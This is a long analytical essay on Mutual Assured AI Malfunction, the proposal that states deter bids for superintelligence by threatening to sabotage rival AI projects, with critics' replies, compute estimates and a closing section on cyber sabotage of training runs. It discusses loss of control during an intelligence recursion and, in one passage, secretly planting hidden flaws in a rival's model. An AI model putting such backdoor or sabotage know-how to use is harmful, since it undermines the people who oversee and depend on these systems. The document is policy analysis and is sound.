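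Mueller also warns against assuming that Beijing shares the American fear of coming second. Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the results and try to use them better. In that case they would want to spy on American AI projects, and an attack might destroy the research they hoped to copy.

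## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: how the proposed deterrent works

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assumes, by contrast, that no major power would wait to copy a rival's superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that such a project would endanger other countries whatever the outcome, because the state that built superintelligence could dominate them if it kept control, and the AI could threaten everyone if it didn't. Rivals would therefore be likely to threaten or use sabotage before the project succeeded, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*.

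The fear of domination depends on superintelligence being decisive in war, and a lead of a few months might not be enough for that. The fear of an AI that nobody controls doesn't depend on this, and friendly countries could share it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that even a state's allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned. But this fear will only influence leaders who take loss of control seriously.

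The authors most want to deter an intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research. They consider it the most plausible route to a monopoly on superintelligence. It is also the stage at which people would have the least oversight of what the AIs were building.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as one part of a "Multipolar Strategy". The other parts are keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and strengthening American industry, for example by making more chips and drones at home. The paper rejects both a race for monopoly and a voluntary moratorium. It argues that a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. Without inspections or a threat of force, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

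### How a "Manhattan Project" could end

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, named after the secret program that built the first atomic bombs. In the paper's version of this proposal, the government uses the Defense Production Act to send chips to a guarded compound in the desert, where top researchers try to build superintelligence for the United States alone.

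The paper argues that China would easily find this project, which satellites could see, and would try to stop it. Keeping spies out would also be hard. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post announcing the paper, Hendrycks points out that many researchers at American labs have family in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance.

A chart in the paper shows how the project could play out. China first either sabotages the project, which leads to escalation, or leaves it alone. If China leaves it alone, either country may pull ahead and start a recursion. A country that loses control of its recursion causes "omnicide," the death of everyone. A country that keeps control may build a superweapon and crush the other. The United States might also control its recursion without getting a superweapon. The paper counts this as escalation too, because Beijing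 would condemn the attempt even if the balance of power had hardly changed.

Of the chart's six branches, two end in escalation, two in omnicide, one in China crushing the United States, and one in the United States crushing China. The chart gives no probabilities, so the number of bad branches doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is. It also omits the endings that supporters of such a project would hope for, such as a deal that China accepts because it is behind. The authors say extreme escalation is the typical result, and the chart is best read as illustrating that judgment.

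### The escalation ladder

The paper's example of an escalation ladder for AI has five levels. The lowest is espionage, in which intelligence agencies read an AI company's internal messages and get into its employees' devices and its buildings to find out what it is making and what an attack would have to hit. Governments already spy on one another routinely.

The next level is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders interfere with a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected, or cause chips to fail more often than they should. Such interference is hard to recognize because training runs often go wrong without it. The paper also puts the theft of model weights on this level. Theft damages nothing, but a commenter defending the paper under an article by two of its critics argued that it is still a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the capability gap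 that rivals fear.

Covert sabotage can slow a project, but on its own it can't deter the developers. If they blame a bug for a failed training run, they don't know that anyone objected to the run. General knowledge that rivals are able and willing to interfere could deter them.

The next level up is open cyberattacks, which might shut down a data center's cooling, disable a nearby power plant or delete code. The victim can tell it was attacked, even if it can't prove by whom, so this is the lowest level at which sabotage also works as a warning.

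The fourth level is a kinetic strike on a data center or the power plant that supplies it. Hendrycks and colleagues think some leaders might consider a strike less dangerous than letting one country risk dominating or destroying the world, but they expect strikes would probably be unnecessary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over racing, also treats kinetic attacks as a last resort. It warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage in other ways, missiles would be the only threat left, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore depends on the lower levels remaining effective.

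The most severe steps are large attacks on many data centers and threats against targets unrelated to AI. From there, escalation between the two countries would work as it does in any other military crisis.

The ladder ranks attacks by how visible and violent they are, but a victim might rank them by the damage done. Secretly ruining a six-month training run could harm a country far more than a drone strike that destroys one power transformer, yet the drone strike is two levels higher. A victim that responded in proportion to the damage might answer covert sabotage with an attack its rival considered much more serious.

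### What exists now and what governments would have to maintain

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the MAIM paper doesn't clearly separate its claim that the standoff already exists from its claim that governments should work to keep it stable. A commenter there who defended the paper agreed that it could have been clearer.

The first claim is based on how exposed AI projects are to attack. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building a standard one, by the paper's estimate, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and adding chips later could be harder still. A bunker also wouldn't stop hackers or disloyal employees, and a rival could interfere during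 the years of construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

But vulnerability doesn't deter anyone until both sides recognize it and believe the other would exploit it. MAIM's proponents are inconsistent about whether this deterrence already exists. The paper calls MAIM today's default condition, while Hendrycks's forum post says the world is "already approaching" it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed presenting the idea, predicts that it will become the default once countries recognize the possibility. The op-ed's version is the easiest to defend, because governments have the means to attack AI projects but don't yet share an understanding that a bid for superintelligence would bring such an attack.

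The second claim is a recommendation, and the authors take their model from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union worried that missile defenses would upset the nuclear balance, so in 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited those defenses and left both countries open to attack. (The United States withdrew in 2002.) Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to protect the vulnerability of AI projects in a similar way, and they propose several measures:

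- Governments should make their escalation ladders clear to one another in advance. A victim would then be less likely to mistake a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war.
- They should develop better cyberattacks against AI projects, so that a government determined to stop one doesn't have to use missiles.
- They should put large data centers in remote areas, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, to keep cities out of the crossfire.
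- They should agree not to fortify data centers. Even a rumor of a bunker could convince a rival that a bid for dominance had begun.
- They should use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections and other transparency. Otherwise a government working from guesses might attack a data center that only runs consumer services.
- They could let AIs do some of the inspecting. Human inspectors might learn secrets unrelated to their task, while an AI could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was following the rules. The paper calls this idea speculative.
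- They should stop chip smuggling, because deterrence may not work on extremist groups or reckless regimes.

The paper also mentions joint off-switches, with which several countries could stop a project together.

Some of these measures are hard to combine. Deterrence requires rivals to know about a cyber arsenal, but a government that demonstrates a particular attack shows its target what to fix. Nuclear powers had less of this problem, since they could test a bomb in public without making it less useful. Remote data centers would save lives in a strike, but they might also make leaders more willing to order one.

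In his post, Hendrycks wants AI companies to concentrate on security levels 3 and 4, which would stop terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees. He considers level 5, which would keep out the most capable governments, a daunting task and much less crucial. Level 5 would also make it harder for other governments to see a company's progress or interfere with it, and MAIM depends on their being able to do both.

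### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The paper presents MAIM as a parallel to mutual assured destruction (MAD). Its diagram of the nuclear case labels MAD stable, and disarmament and a first strike by either side unstable. The AI diagram has the same structure but replaces the first strike with a bid for dominance. The paper adds that MAIM wouldn't replace MAD, because the superpowers would be vulnerable to both at once.

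In their later essay, Hendrycks and Khoja call the comparison a teaching device and say the two systems differ significantly in structure.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| Threat | Destruction of the attacker's country | Loss of the AI project |
| Timing | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What a state must see | Incoming missiles and who launched them | How close a rival is to superintelligence |
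| What must survive | Enough nuclear weapons to retaliate | The ability to sabotage the project |

MAIM threatens much less harm than MAD, so the threat has to be much more certain. Suppose a nuclear attack would bring some gain, and retaliation would do the attacker 20 times as much harm. The attacker can expect a net loss if the chance of retaliation is more than 1 in 21, or about 5%. Now suppose superintelligence would be worth 20 times what the project to build it costs, and a sabotaged country would lose only what it spent on the project. If rivals stop the project with probability *q*, the country can expect a net loss only when (1 − *q*) × 20 is less than 1, which means *q* must be above 95%.

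These numbers are only illustrative. If a country's leader feared losing control of the AI, or if rivals also threatened the country's other assets, a lower chance of sabotage would be enough to deter it. But the example shows why keeping projects vulnerable is so important to the proposal. Under MAD, a small chance of retaliation may be enough to deter an attack, whereas a government could make a bid for superintelligence worthwhile merely by making sabotage difficult.

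If a country ever launches a retaliatory nuclear strike, MAD has failed. MAIM's threat is carried out earlier, so governments might sabotage each other's projects several times at the lower levels of escalation without the standoff breaking down. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program before it produced a bomb. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise describes the core of MAIM as preventive sabotage, not a retaliatory strike. The TIME op-ed blurs this distinction by warning that a dangerous rival project should "provoke retaliation," although the rival hasn't attacked anyone yet.

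For the same reason, Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who sabotaged it. A country considering a bid for dominance only has to expect that someone will sabotage it. Wildeford and Delaney include clear attribution among seven features that make MAD work. The others are an obvious red line, attacks that the victim can see coming, forces that survive a first strike, retaliation that gets through, weapons that are hard to lose control of, and a shared understanding of all this. They doubt that AI deterrence has these features, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of them only matter for deterrence by retaliation.

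MAIM demands more of intelligence agencies than MAD does. Sensors can detect a missile launch within minutes, and a large launch leaves little doubt about what it means. A government watching a rival's AI project can count chips and photograph data centers, but AI Frontiers notes that it is much harder to observe progress from new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that MAIM only works if there is some stage of progress that rivals can recognize and interrupt, and if interrupting it prevents superintelligence.

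The two systems also protect different things. Under MAD, the superpowers left their cities exposed and hid their missiles in submarines and silos. Under MAIM, data centers are left exposed as the cities were, even though they might produce the weapon that everyone fears. A sabotaged country would lose its AI project but keep its hackers, missiles and nuclear weapons, so it could still hit back. A country without an advanced AI project, such as Russia, could also take part by threatening American data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country in Russia's position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models, which is another reason they oppose fortified data centers.

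MAIM is also meant to be more temporary than MAD, which has helped prevent nuclear war for generations. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to delay superintelligence for "some years" while governments build a system of deterrence that they can verify more reliably.

### MIRI's "Threat of Sabotage" scenario

In May 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a research agenda titled *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). It describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt," countries together build the means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them. In "US National Project," the US government races to control AI worldwide. In "Light-Touch," private companies lead, much as they do now. "Threat of Sabotage" is the agenda's version of MAIM, in which countries keep AI weak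 by threatening to interfere with one another's projects.

They rate each scenario on four dangers. The last is that the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
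| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher think mutual sabotage would be safer than an American race in two respects, but that both carry a high risk of war. They rate that risk higher than in the Light-Touch scenario, where governments do less to stop each other. These ratings are the judgments of two researchers at an institute that wants a halt, and they say they are quite uncertain how likely or stable a sabotage standoff would be.

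The deterrent's stability would depend mainly on how well countries can see each other's progress, how well they can sabotage it, and the breakout time. Breakout time is how long a country would need to advance secretly from a permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. Rivals have to notice the attempt and stop it within that time. In *AI 2027*, nine months pass between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence. If a rival needed three months to understand what was happening and two more to decide on a response, its sabotage would have four months to work. If the same advance took six weeks, the rival would find out too late. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most projections for a recursion run from months to years.

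Barnett and Scher think visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably both high at present, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. That would change if someone could reach dangerous capabilities with a little extra training on an existing model. Sabotage might also get harder over time, because each side would fix the weaknesses its rival had already used and might eventually run out of methods that still worked. They also doubt that leaders would be willing to destroy data centers, since even milder sabotage has typically happened in wartime.

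Like Hendrycks, they conclude that AI projects would need an intermediate level of security, strong enough to keep model weights from terrorists but weak enough that other governments could watch and interfere. Countries could let each other monitor their AI projects, as the Treaty on Open Skies once let them fly over each other's territory. Agreements could also ban data centers in bunkers or on submarines. The escalation ladder should have no large jumps between levels and should include ways to de-escalate.

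Countries could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centers and chip factories. The precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the major naval powers scrapped existing warships. But once AIs can do AI research by themselves, a country might break out quickly even with little compute. Governments might then have to delete their most capable models and go back to weaker ones. This would be difficult to verify, because a model is a file and a government could hide a copy.

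Hendrycks and colleagues would aim sabotage at especially dangerous projects and leave everyday AI services alone, while in Barnett and Scher's scenario for MIRI, the threat of sabotage limits AI capabilities in general. Even then, Barnett and Scher think, countries that no longer feared one another might rush toward superintelligence to get rich, and lose control of it. They would therefore use the standoff as a step toward an international off switch. With enough monitoring and limits on data centers, they say, the standoff would look much like the off switch.

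## Objections to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the replies

Critics of MAIM often talk past its defenders. Some dispute the prediction that sabotage will hold states back, and others dispute the advice to rely on it. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and had already criticized the idea with Peter Wildeford. For simplicity, the article assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging. It reduces the argument to three claims, each of which takes the earlier ones for granted:

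1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
2. China will then carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

The descriptive conclusion is that, if all three hold, the United States won't build superintelligence alone. The normative conclusion is that people should help both countries advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, because that is the safest likely path.

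Delaney puts the probability that China expects to lose its power at about 70%, the probability that it then causes a six-month delay through sabotage at about 60%, and the probability that the United States then backs down at about 60%. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. In 30% of cases, China never expects to lose its power. In 28%, it expects this but doesn't cause a six-month delay. In the remaining 17%, the sabotage works but the United States refuses to back down, which on these estimates happens in two out of five cases of successful sabotage.

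The 25% figure is better evidence of whether sabotage would work than of whether the threat of sabotage would work on its own. Delaney's second claim requires real attacks, but in a perfect standoff nobody attacks because nobody makes a bid for AI dominance.

Several critics doubt that leaders would see the danger. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China could probably steal an American superintelligence and stay competitive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive AI development could quickly put the leader far ahead. They also say that spies and military hackers need little reason to watch a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on them.

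This shows China would have the means ready, but not that Xi would order their use. Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. For now the critics have the stronger argument on this point, though a few frightening demonstrations could quickly change minds in Beijing.

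### Whether a rival could see it coming

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, made the observability objection in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold expects governments to misjudge how close a rival is because better algorithms are much harder to see than chips and data centers. For example, China's DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost far less than its American competitors.

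A false alarm or a missed breakthrough could be disastrous. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, concludes that it is surging ahead in AI, and attacks. A breakthrough could be missed if American spies overlook a new kind of model, and China then reaches superintelligence unopposed.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for superintelligence, and spies flag 90% of real bids but also 10% of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 of the 50 real bids and 95 of the 950 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. A leader who was sure an attack would work, and who thought domination more than about twice as bad as a needless attack, would still attack on every alarm. Arnold worries that each side would understand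 this about the other and try to attack first.

MAIM also needs spying that a rival may not tolerate, because an agent who can see how close the rival is to superintelligence can probably copy its methods too. Each government would have reason to spread false information that made its projects look less advanced. Arnold thinks American agencies would find it harder to get inside Chinese AI companies than Chinese agencies would to get inside American ones, although Chinese companies publish many of their models.

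Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. A frightened government that had never heard of MAIM could still bomb a harmless data center. They add that inspections would improve visibility, and that states will accept them only if forced to.

MAIM's defenders are right that the danger doesn't originate with MAIM. But under MAIM, governments would build cyber arsenals and plan attacks now, while most of the inspections are still proposals. Until inspectors are at work, Arnold has the stronger case, because MAIM would make it easier for a false alarm to lead to an attack.

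Events in 2026 support Arnold too. In December, Anthropic published performance charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to a Chinese-language report by 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Until then, anyone who judged Anthropic by its products would have underestimated it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that outsiders can't see what goes on inside AI companies.

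### What smaller training runs change

The same disclosure raised a harder problem for MAIM. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including the later stages of training. Some of these models were the most capable in the world when they came out, and many used considerably fewer operations. Outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. Kaplan also wrote that most of the recent growth in model capabilities had come from better algorithms rather than additional compute.

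A training run of 10^26 operations is only about five times the size of GPT-4's. An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second and might sustain 40% of that during training, so about 30,000 of them would finish in 100 days. With networking and cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, or 4% of what Amazon's New Carlisle site can supply to its computing hardware. In *AI 2027*, China has the equivalent of three million H100s in mid-2026, a hundred times as many. A run this size would fit in a small part of a giant data center, or in a modest one that would not draw a satellite analyst's attention.

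The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. The presence or absence of a giant data center is therefore weak evidence of whether someone is trying to build superintelligence.

The compute needed to match a known level of ability also falls fast. An older estimate put the fall at about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year among models from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take between about 2 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 a year from now, well below GPT-4's total. These figures apply to catching up with a level that someone has already reached, and reaching it first takes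 more compute.

That distinction is the best defense of MAIM here. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models leaves room for exceptions, and that the strongest models probably used more. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If so, training it in 100 days would need about 450,000 H100s and 600 megawatts, which is large enough to be visible again. This is an informed outsider's guess, however, and outsiders' earlier guesses about Anthropic have just turned out to be too high.

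MAIM's main target, a recursion, is also larger than any single run. It would need compute for huge numbers of AI researchers and all their experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and argues that this matters more than its research lead of a few months. Destroying much of that compute would slow a recursion.

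If training runs get smaller and the dangerous work can move among dozens of sites that also serve customers, an attacker who wants to be sure of stopping it has to hit most of them. That would be a much bigger attack than MAIM is meant to involve, and it would look like war. Narrower sabotage might miss the work.

### What would trigger sabotage

MIRI tests MAIM against standard deterrence theory by asking for a clearly communicated red line (the act that would trigger the threatened response), a credible threat, and consequences severe enough to change the other side's mind. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM's red line is an intelligence recursion.

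Delaney objects that a company can automate its research gradually, which strategists call salami slicing. It can hand a bit more of the work to AI each month and make each training run a bit larger than the last, so that no single step gives a rival an occasion to act.

The line is unclear even to people inside a company. The evaluation group METR had extensive access to Anthropic, and in November 2026 it published its findings on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public version had several plausible interpretations. Both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain. If people with a company's cooperation can't confidently tell how far it has automated its research, a foreign intelligence officer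 with a few stolen messages probably can't either.

Hendrycks and Khoja's broader reply is that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and nobody has tried to find out. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" still constrain people. If verbal warnings fail, a state can use mild sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far. Delaney similarly argues that Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would get a jet shot down over a NATO country, but would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

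MAIM's defenders are right about deterrence in general. In their examples, though, such as a power grid going dark or a jet crossing a border, everyone can tell that the act has occurred, even if they can't predict the response. A rival may not know that an intelligence recursion has begun, and the developers may honestly deny it. Covert sabotage is also a poor warning, since the victim may not notice it.

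David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would make the red line useless. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take longer, and say that states could agree on earlier red lines if recursion proved too late. They seem to have the stronger argument about speed. Earlier red lines would leave more time, but they would also forbid work that companies regard as routine.

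Better measurements could help. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide up their compute. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to check these figures. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would promise not to go past a given loss until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

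A loss figure is much more precise than "recursion." But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Only the company training the model can measure the loss, so Beijing would have to trust the company's number or steal it. Much of the information that would reassure a rival would also help it catch up. Anthropic, for example, withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers, presumably including Chinese ones.

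### Whether a state would risk war: the RAND commentary

Three political scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US military, replied to *Superintelligence Strategy* eight days after it appeared. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (2025) doubt that either government would carry out the threat and think relying on it would be dangerous. Mazarr restates their case in the later essay.

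The first objection is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. China's intercontinental missiles mostly carry nuclear warheads, and an American radar operator couldn't tell if one carried conventional explosives instead.

Even with the means to attack, a president or general secretary would want a good reason to start a war. The RAND researchers don't expect intelligence about a rival's AI to be reliable enough to provide one, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because a rival that reaches superintelligence before the attack may be able to block it. The attacker therefore has to move early, when the evidence is weakest.

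From this they predict that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Rehman and colleagues also object that the threat is "unilateral and coercive." The LessWrong post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes a game-theoretic version of the instability complaint, arguing that MAIM never settles into a state where neither side gains by changing course.

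Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defense. They expect norms to catch up as officials understand what superintelligence would mean, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that hacking a project or cutting off its chip supply could disrupt it without missiles.

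RAND's argument about missiles is the stronger one. No nuclear power has bombed another's homeland on this scale to prevent a future danger, and "self-defense" normally refers to an attack that has begun or is about to. A country whose data centers were bombed is also unlikely to accept that the data centers were themselves an act of aggression. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces that a strike could seem more hostile than the attacker intended.

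The objection is much weaker against covert sabotage. Governments already hack one another without going to war, and a single project has fewer sites than a whole industry. An American AI company may worry about Chinese hackers even if China isn't willing to bomb sites in Indiana. The threat is therefore most believable for the mildest attacks, so MAIM depends on whether those attacks would achieve enough.

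### How much delay sabotage would buy

Rehman and colleagues also argue that even a believable threat of sabotage might not persuade a government to stop its AI program. The government loses the program whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. If the losses are the same, it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A determined rival would have to divert money and effort from research to protecting its project. It might choose less dangerous methods if those attracted less sabotage. By ignoring repeated warnings, it would also reveal its intentions. This reply is sensible, but it defends a more modest goal for MAIM. Making a dangerous project slower and more expensive has some value, but it doesn't stop the project.

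"Superintelligence Strategy" could have drawn a better reply from its own proposal, which asks governments to give up only bids for dominance, not AI altogether. A country that stayed out of a recursion could keep its chatbots, ordinary research and data centers. If it went ahead and a rival attacked, it might lose some of these too, so being attacked could leave it worse off than staying out. The RAND argument fails to the extent that a country can stop the dangerous work and keep the rest. But the country would find it as hard as its rivals would to tell which work is dangerous.

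How long a delay would last depends on the method. From mildest to most extreme, Delaney's list runs as follows:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centers
- sabotage by hired criminals, who might cut fiber-optic cables or damage grid connections
- assassinations of leading AI researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centers and power grids
- small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
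- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continental United States

Delaney thinks an electromagnetic pulse could set AI back by years, but that China is far less likely to carry out the attacks that would cause the longest delays. Threats to carry out those attacks are therefore the hardest to believe.

Kaplan's figures imply that the short delays would be even shorter. If a run of 10^26 operations takes 30,000 chips 100 days, a company with 300,000 chips to spare could repeat it in as little as 10 days. Sabotage that the developers catch early would delay them by a few weeks. Algorithms are also harder to destroy than buildings, because copies exist in many places and researchers remember how they work, and killing the researchers would be a far graver act than crashing their computers.

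Secretly corrupting a model might do more. China could plant hidden flaws in an American model during training, or merely claim that it had. The Pentagon might then be afraid to give that model control of anything important, leaving the United States with a superintelligence it couldn't safely use in war. Delaney mentions this tactic only in passing, but it deserves more attention because doubts about a model are easy to create and could take a long time to remove. Whether the tactic would work depends on details of cyber sabotage that neither side of this debate examines closely.

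The skeptics are right that mild sabotage probably can't stop a rich and determined country. It might still delay one by the six months that Delaney's definition requires, particularly if the attacks continued. Whether a six-month delay is useful depends on what the two governments do with the time.

### Hardening and the missile problem

Several of MAIM's critics recommend responding to the threat of sabotage with better protection. Under Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium," the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. They would also improve their intelligence gathering and stay roughly level in the technology. The United States would hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that no attack could cripple it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller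 similarly want the AI industry to be able to ride out an attack.

Mazarr makes a good historical argument against MAIM. He says that second-strike forces kept the peace in the Cold War, and that MAIM reverses this approach by making the first strike a standing policy.

Mazarr's proposal rests on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives anyone control of the world. Then a country that is slightly behind has little to fear from a rival's well-protected data centers. But if recursive self-improvement compressed a decade of progress into a year, the same protection would shield a country making a bid for control. Its rival could rely only on a promise of restraint, and Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

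Hendrycks and Khoja object that a company in a race couldn't spare the time and effort to harden its data centers. Kaplan's figures weaken this objection too, at least for training, because a 40-megawatt site would be far easier to bury than a 1,000-megawatt one. Running millions of AI researchers would still take much more power.

MAIM's proponents also reply that a country which hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate has shown hostile intent, so its rivals could consider "sober next steps." This is their weakest reply, because hacking would no longer work once the projects were hardened, and those steps would presumably involve explosives. *Against racing to AGI* warns about this situation, in which missiles are the only threat left.

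Hardening is also poor evidence of hostility, because an American company might only want to keep Chinese spies from stealing its weights. A policy of leaving American AI projects open to Chinese intelligence would be hard to defend in Congress.

### Deterrence compared with a race

These objections do not show that racing would be safer. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a race would raise the risk of nuclear war and leave too little time for safety research, and that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser anyway. It recommends cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence, and predicts that this would bring most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk. In their most convincing reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that an undeclared race would involve the same spying, false alarms and temptation to strike first, without the agreed warnings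 and inspections they want to add.

This is a persuasive reason to want the warnings and inspections, but a less persuasive one to prepare sabotage. The RAND authors would also choose transparency and restraint, but would drop the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt unless someone could detect and stop violations. They are probably right, since neither government has shown much interest in inspections so far.

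Delaney leaves readers to decide by estimating how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would help people learn to control superintelligence, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one that America dominated. He estimates that sabotage leads to a slowdown in 25% of cases and to American defiance in 17%. As a rough comparison, suppose that one in five acts of defiance ended in nuclear war, and that such a war would be about as bad as losing control of superintelligence. Sabotage would then do more good than harm only if the slowdown cut the chance of losing control by more than about 13 percentage points. On these numbers, someone who puts the initial chance at 5% should oppose MAIM, while someone who puts it at 50% might reasonably accept the risk.

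## Cyber sabotage of a rival's training runs

Cyber sabotage is the most believable threat behind MAIM, but it might delay the victim very little. Few kinds of hacking would easily delay a well-prepared company by the six months that Delaney's estimate requires.

### Four kinds of attack

Hackers could steal a model, cut off a data center's power or cooling, destroy equipment, or secretly corrupt a training run. The table gives rough judgments for a company that keeps backups and has more than one site.

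| Attack | When the victim notices | How the project recovers | Chance of identifying the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Within hours, much later or never | Nothing to repair | Fair, given months |
| Loss of power or cooling | Within minutes | Restart from a saved copy, at another site if necessary | Fair, given weeks or months |
| Destruction of equipment | At once, or after months if it looks like wear | Use spare chips or wait for new ones | Fair if sudden, poor if gradual |
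| Quiet corruption of training | Weeks or months later, or never | Go back to a clean copy and train again | Poor |

Theft speeds up the thief's work and delays the victim's only indirectly, for example if new security rules make it harder for researchers to share code. Investigators can often link a theft to a government by comparing the hackers' tools and servers with those from earlier break-ins.

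A loss of power or cooling stops a training run immediately, but developers plan for interruptions. They regularly save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, because large runs often break down even without sabotage. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. If a company saves a checkpoint every three hours, a sudden shutdown wipes out an hour and a half of training on average, and most of the delay comes from getting the site running again.

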